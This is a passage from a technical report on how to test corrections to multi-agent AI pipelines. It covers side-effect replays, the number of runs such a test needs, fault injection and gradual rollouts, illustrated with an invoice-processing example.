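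All five studies mainly measure whether the final task succeeded, which can hide side effects. In *ReplayRCA*, for example, the scoring program compares the shop's final state with the expected one, so it would catch an unwanted refund. But it checks only the net change in stock and the emails the task required, so as described it would miss a wrong stock adjustment that the agent later reversed, or an extra email that confused a customer.

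### A test for side effects

A test of what else a correction changes needs the same replays but broader measurements. The invoice company could run one as follows:

1. Record several hundred runs, and have someone establish the right output for each agent.
2. Pick runs in which an agent made a mistake, including some that succeeded anyway.
3. Replay each run from the same point with the original output, with the right output, and with a plausible wrong one. Also try wrong corrections on runs in which the agent had made no mistake.
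4. Let all the later agents continue several times in each version, using test copies of the bank and other outside systems.
5. Compare every later output and action with the placebo replays.

Successful runs that contain a mistake are especially useful. Correcting the mistake can't improve the final result, so any consistent change in that result is harm. For example, if B compensates for A's missing digit, the original run may succeed and the correction will break it. A test that used only failed runs could miss this. In the records that *MASIF* analysed, 54% of successful runs contained at least one local mistake.

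Suppose the correction from 900 to 1,900 dollars arrives after C has paid the supplier 900.

| Agent | Right result after the correction | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| B, approval | refers the order to a manager | keeps the old approval |
| C, payment | waits for the manager, then sends the missing 1,000 | sends another 1,900 |
| D, month's spending | 41,900 | 42,800, because it counts both 900 and 1,900 |
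| E, tax region | same region | picks a different region |

A check that the supplier has received at least 1,900 dollars would pass even if C had sent 2,800 in all.

These comparisons are harder because the agents' output ordinarily varies between runs. Suppose E picks different tax regions in 4% of pairs of placebo replays. If it also picks different regions in about 4% of pairs that match a corrected replay with a placebo replay, there is no sign that the correction affected E. If it does so in 10%, the extra 6 points suggest a side effect. For free text, the developers would again have to compare conclusions rather than wording.

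Comparing what each agent received also helps, as Yu and colleagues did in their REPA experiments on inserted errors. If D's report is wrong, the comparison shows whether D ignored the new total or never got it. Yu and colleagues also scored the severity of the errors in each version separately, because a large change in an agent's output may be an improvement.

The test should also vary the timing of the correction. The company could apply the same correction before B reads the total, after B approves the order, and after C pays. Canale and Soulis found that corrections at the final step worked 90% of the time, compared with 29% for those between the middle and the three-quarter point of a run. But the early and late corrections were made in different runs, and many of the runs corrected at the end were missing only one last action. Applying the same correction at several points in one run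 would separate the effect of timing from the differences between runs. GPT-6.1 Sol's results suggest that correcting earlier isn't always better. As a live supervisor, it tended to step in early and make the agent look something up, and its effect was 14.5 points smaller than when it corrected the same runs afterwards.

The size of the correction matters because of rules such as B's 1,000-dollar limit. The test could correct A's figure to 950 dollars, which is below the limit, to 1,001 dollars, which is just above it, and to 1,900 dollars, which is a large change. If a checker adjusts A's figures repeatedly, the test should also vary the delay and strength of the adjustments together, since both determine whether the errors oscillate.

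Replaying the run with wrong corrections shows how accurate a corrector needs to be. If right corrections raise the success rate by 40 points and wrong ones lower it by 60, the corrector has to be right more than 60% of the time to improve the success rate overall. If wrong corrections also lead to payments that the company can't recover, it would have to be right even more often.

### How many runs the test needs

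Small side effects are easy to miss. Suppose 95% of runs succeed after a placebo replay and the correction lowers this to 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no drop, the number of independent runs needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The next factor measures how much the results vary from run to run, and the 0.05 at the end is the size of the drop. Because the drop is squared, detecting a smaller one takes far more runs.

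| Success after the correction, compared with 95% after the placebo | Runs needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 85% | about 140 |
| 90% | about 430 |
| 93% | about 2,200 |
| 94% | about 8,200 |

*MASIF* has 50 successful runs in each set-up. With 50 independent runs in each group, a fall from 95% would be reliably detectable only if it reached about 76% or lower. Partly for this reason, the paper's results for successful runs neither establish harm nor rule it out.

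Five replays of the same recorded run give less information than five independent runs, because a task that is hard in one replay is hard in the others. If the results of replaying one run have a correlation of 0.5, five replays give about as much information as 1.7 independent runs. The company would then need about 260 recorded runs, each replayed five times, to match 430 independent runs.

Replaying the same runs in both groups makes the comparison more precise because differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Canale and Soulis estimate that comparing two correctors on the same failures takes about 84 failures to detect a 10-point difference in score and 337 to detect a 5-point difference. The number of runs needed for a side-effect test would depend on how much the correction's effect varies between runs, which a small trial could estimate.

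A test should count rare but serious side effects individually, because they might barely change the average success rate. If a correction causes a double payment in 1% of runs, the test needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance that at least one occurs.

### Users, outside systems and load

A replay reuses what people said in the original run, but a correction can change how they respond. Li and colleagues sent the user's recorded messages again even when the assistant's new replies would have prompted different ones. In the invoice company, a manager who receives a corrected order might ask the supplier about it, and a replay would miss that conversation because it never happened in the original run.

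Outside systems also change between the original run and the replay. In one of Luan and colleagues' runs, a request to Wikipedia succeeded the first time but failed during the replay because Wikipedia had received too many requests. A test copy of the bank avoids sending real money, but it may accept a refund that the real bank would reject. Companies also update the language models they offer online, so a replay several months later may use a different model.

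Even recording the steps can affect the agents. To make individual steps replaceable, Bonagiri and colleagues required their agent to write each one in a fixed format. The agent solved 75% of the school mathematics problems before any repairs, while the same model writing freely solved 88%. Comparing a corrected replay with a placebo replay controls for the format, since both use it, but the correction might still have a different effect in the normal system.

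Replaying one run at a time is also a poor test of load, because only a large correction, such as one to 30,000 orders, is likely to overload the servers. To test for that, developers have to replay many runs at once, at a realistic rate, while new orders keep arriving.

### Injecting faults on purpose

*A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) describes chaos engineering as deliberately introducing faults into a live system and observing how it responds. For example, Netflix's Chaos Monkey randomly shuts down servers to check that the system replaces them. This method tests whether a system keeps running but doesn't check that its answers are correct.

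*ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies the idea to agents, with configurable faults that imitate those of systems in real use. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 records of runs from five multi-agent systems to test whether software can find the fault from the records. They cover ten types of fault and include matching runs without a fault.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied faults such as lost, delayed, incomplete or corrupted messages between agents. They made more than 29,000 runs of 100 tasks. Runs without a fault passed through the same interception software as the others, to control for the software's own effects. The researchers counted a fault only after confirming that it had reached its target, which 15,882 did.

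About 21% of the failures produced no immediate sign of trouble. That share was 76% for messages that arrived incomplete, because the receiving agent could still read them and carry on. A flat arrangement of agents completed 53% of tasks despite the faults, while a chain and a hierarchy each completed about 3%. The flat arrangement did better mainly when a later agent could get the missing evidence another way. These rates depend on which messages Zhou and colleagues disturbed, so they can't be used to predict how often faults would make ordinary tasks fail.

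A correction is also a message, so the same faults can affect it. The new total might reach D but not C, so the monthly report shows 1,900 dollars while the supplier has received 900. Or B might receive the new total without the instruction to reconsider its approval. Developers could add such faults to the replays and check whether the pipeline detects that its agents are using different totals. They could also slow the language model's responses during a large correction to see whether retries accumulate.

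Existing software supports only part of this. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a program that can disturb messages between agents and calls to models and tools, and that saves matching records of normal and disturbed runs. The program doesn't yet compare the records, so users have to do that themselves.

### Starting with a small share of the work

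After replays and fault tests, a company can try a lasting correction, such as a new version of agent A, on a small share of real work. This tests the correction with the live users and outside systems that replays leave out. Assigning orders to the new version at random keeps it from getting only the easy ones.

Suppose 30 orders arrive each minute and the new version handles 1% of them, or 18 an hour. Collecting 430 would take about a day. If the company already knows from thousands of checked orders that the old version leads to the right result 95% of the time, about 190 orders with the new version are enough to detect a drop to 90%, and collecting them would take under 11 hours.

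Testing a new version on a small share of orders can't reveal every problem. If the new version calls the language model twice as often, it adds only 1% to the total number of calls while it handles 1% of the orders, but doubles the total when it handles all of them. The company should therefore raise the share in steps and watch the queues and retries at each step.

Errors are also harder to spot when an agent combines many orders. D adds up the orders from both versions of A, so its monthly total mixes the two groups. If the new version overstates every order total by 10%, D's figure will be only about 0.1% too high during the trial, and probably nobody will notice. The company could catch the error before the new version takes over by having D report the two groups separately.
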